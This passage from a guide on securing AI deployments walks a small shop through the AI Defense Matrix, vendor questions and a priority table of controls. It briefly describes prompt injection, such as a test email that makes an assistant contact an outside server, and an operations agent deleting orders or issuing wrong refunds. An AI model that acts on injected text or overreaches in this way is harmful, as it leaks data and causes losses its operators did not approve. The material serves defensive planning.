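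Once the shop knows what it needs, it has to find out whether anyone sells it. In May 2026, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu published the AI Defense Matrix. It is a grid that crosses eight classes of assets a company has to protect with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Yu had previously designed a similar grid for ordinary security products.

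The table paraphrases two of the six columns of the *AI Defense Matrix* and adds examples from the shop.

| Asset class | At the shop | Protect | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI workload platforms** | None, because it rents its models | Harden servers and check the models they load | Restore the platform |
| **AI coding and orchestration tools** | Harness, system prompts, plugins | Harden prompts and allow only approved plugins | Return to earlier prompts and settings |
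| **AI-generated code** | Scripts the agent writes | Scan for insecure code | Rewrite or replace it |
| **AI traffic** | Requests to models and tools | Use gateways | Switch to another network route |
| **AI model** | The rented models | Filter access and protect the model's weights | Restore a version or change provider |
| **Training data** | None | Restrict access | Restore clean copies and retrain |
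| **Runtime AI data** | Prompts, retrieved files, agent memory | Defend against injection and mask sensitive data | Restore and rebuild the search index |
| **AI agent identities** | The operations agent's accounts | Issue narrow, short-lived credentials | Set up the identities again |

In *The AI Defense Matrix*, Zeltser and Yu suggest marking each of the 48 cells as covered, partly covered or absent, starting with governance. The shop can skip the rows for assets it doesn't have. The categories may still change. Zeltser wrote in an article for the training organisation SANS that he and Yu weren't certain they had grouped the assets correctly. For two rows, the table uses the newer names from Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI*.

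The accompanying catalogue lists 239 products, and almost half of them cover one cell, protecting runtime AI data. More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Nine products cover response, and two cover recovery. According to Zeltser, the main reason for the imbalance is that software can do much of the protecting and detecting, while response and recovery depend more on people.

The number of products in a cell doesn't show how well they work or how much a company needs them. The catalogue also excludes general-purpose tools, such as the ordinary database backup the shop could use to restore orders that the operations agent deletes. A product can't easily replace someone who knows how to stop the agent at night and find out which refunds were wrong. For an empty cell, Zeltser recommends a process with a named owner. RockCyber suggests starting with the most autonomous agent and checking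 whether the company could recover from a bad day, who is responsible and what any improvement would cost.

### Turning a need into questions for a vendor

Suppose the shop wants to stop the document assistant from showing staff files to the wrong employees. It needs a permission check before a passage enters the prompt. Dozens of vendors in the cell for protecting runtime data will offer a filter instead, so the shop should ask for a demonstration with two test employees and one file that only the first may open. It should also find out whether its file store already supports permission checks.

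| The shop's need | Cell | Questions for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop offensive replies** | Protect runtime data | How many of our own harmless messages does it block? What happens to the chatbot if your service fails? Which data leaves our network? |
| **Stop refunds to the wrong card** | Protect agent identities | Can it check the card against our payment records? How quickly can we revoke the agent's credentials, including for work it has handed to another agent? |
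| **Restrict the agent's tools** | Protect orchestration tools | Which tools and plugins can it see? Which calls can it block, and which bypass it? |
| **Undo a mass deletion** | Recover | Which systems can it restore? Will you show us on a copy of our order database? |

Zeltser recommends asking which AI asset a product protects, whether it works without the vendor's wider platform, which features are available now, whether the buyer already owns something equivalent, and what evidence supports each claim. The first question rules out products that are labeled "AI security" but use AI to protect ordinary computers.

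Buyers should take particular care with products that claim broad coverage. Only 16 of the catalogue's products cover a single cell, and about a third of all coverage claims concern something other than the product's central purpose. Buyers should ask what the vendor originally built the product to do and test the added features separately. They should also ask how they could export their data and settings if another company bought the vendor, since the vendors of more than one in ten of the products have already been bought.

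### First, second and third priorities

The table gives a starting order for a deployment that already meets its legal duties and has no unnecessary access. If several rows apply, the shop should begin with the one with the largest expected loss.

Whatever it chooses, the shop should record its estimates and compare them with events after six months. Suppose it estimates that permission checks and closed channels will stop 85% of four leaks a year, leaving 0.6 a year. If that were right, the chance of three or more leaks in six months would be less than 1 in 200, so that many leaks would mean the estimate was probably wrong. Six months without a leak would be much weaker evidence that the controls work, because the chance of that would be about one in seven even if they did nothing. Both calculations assume that leaks happen independently and that the shop notices them.

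| Deployment feature | First | Second | Third | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public users, no private data or tools** | Content guardrail | Limits on messages and spending | Regular scanner tests and a short adaptive search | Most complaints are about wrong answers or blocked customers |
| **Private files and readers with different rights** | Permission check at retrieval | Closed outward channels | Redaction or another filter | A marker secret reaches the wrong employee, or most leaks are pastes into other services |
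| **Private data and text from strangers** | Closed outward channels | Permission check at retrieval | Injection detector | A test email makes the assistant contact an outside server |
| **Power to pay, delete or send** | Narrow tools and credentials, with written rules | Approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and tested backups | Adaptive red-teaming and a separate log | Managers approve planted bad refunds, or losses come from many small actions below the limit |
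| **Long unattended runs with paid calls** | Spending limit for each task | Limit on the provider account | Alerts for unusual use | The bill exceeds the limit, or normal tasks keep stopping |
| **Decisions the owner must justify** | Complete records that the harness can't change | A named reviewer with power to overrule | Regular reconstruction of past decisions | An investigator has to ask colleagues what happened |
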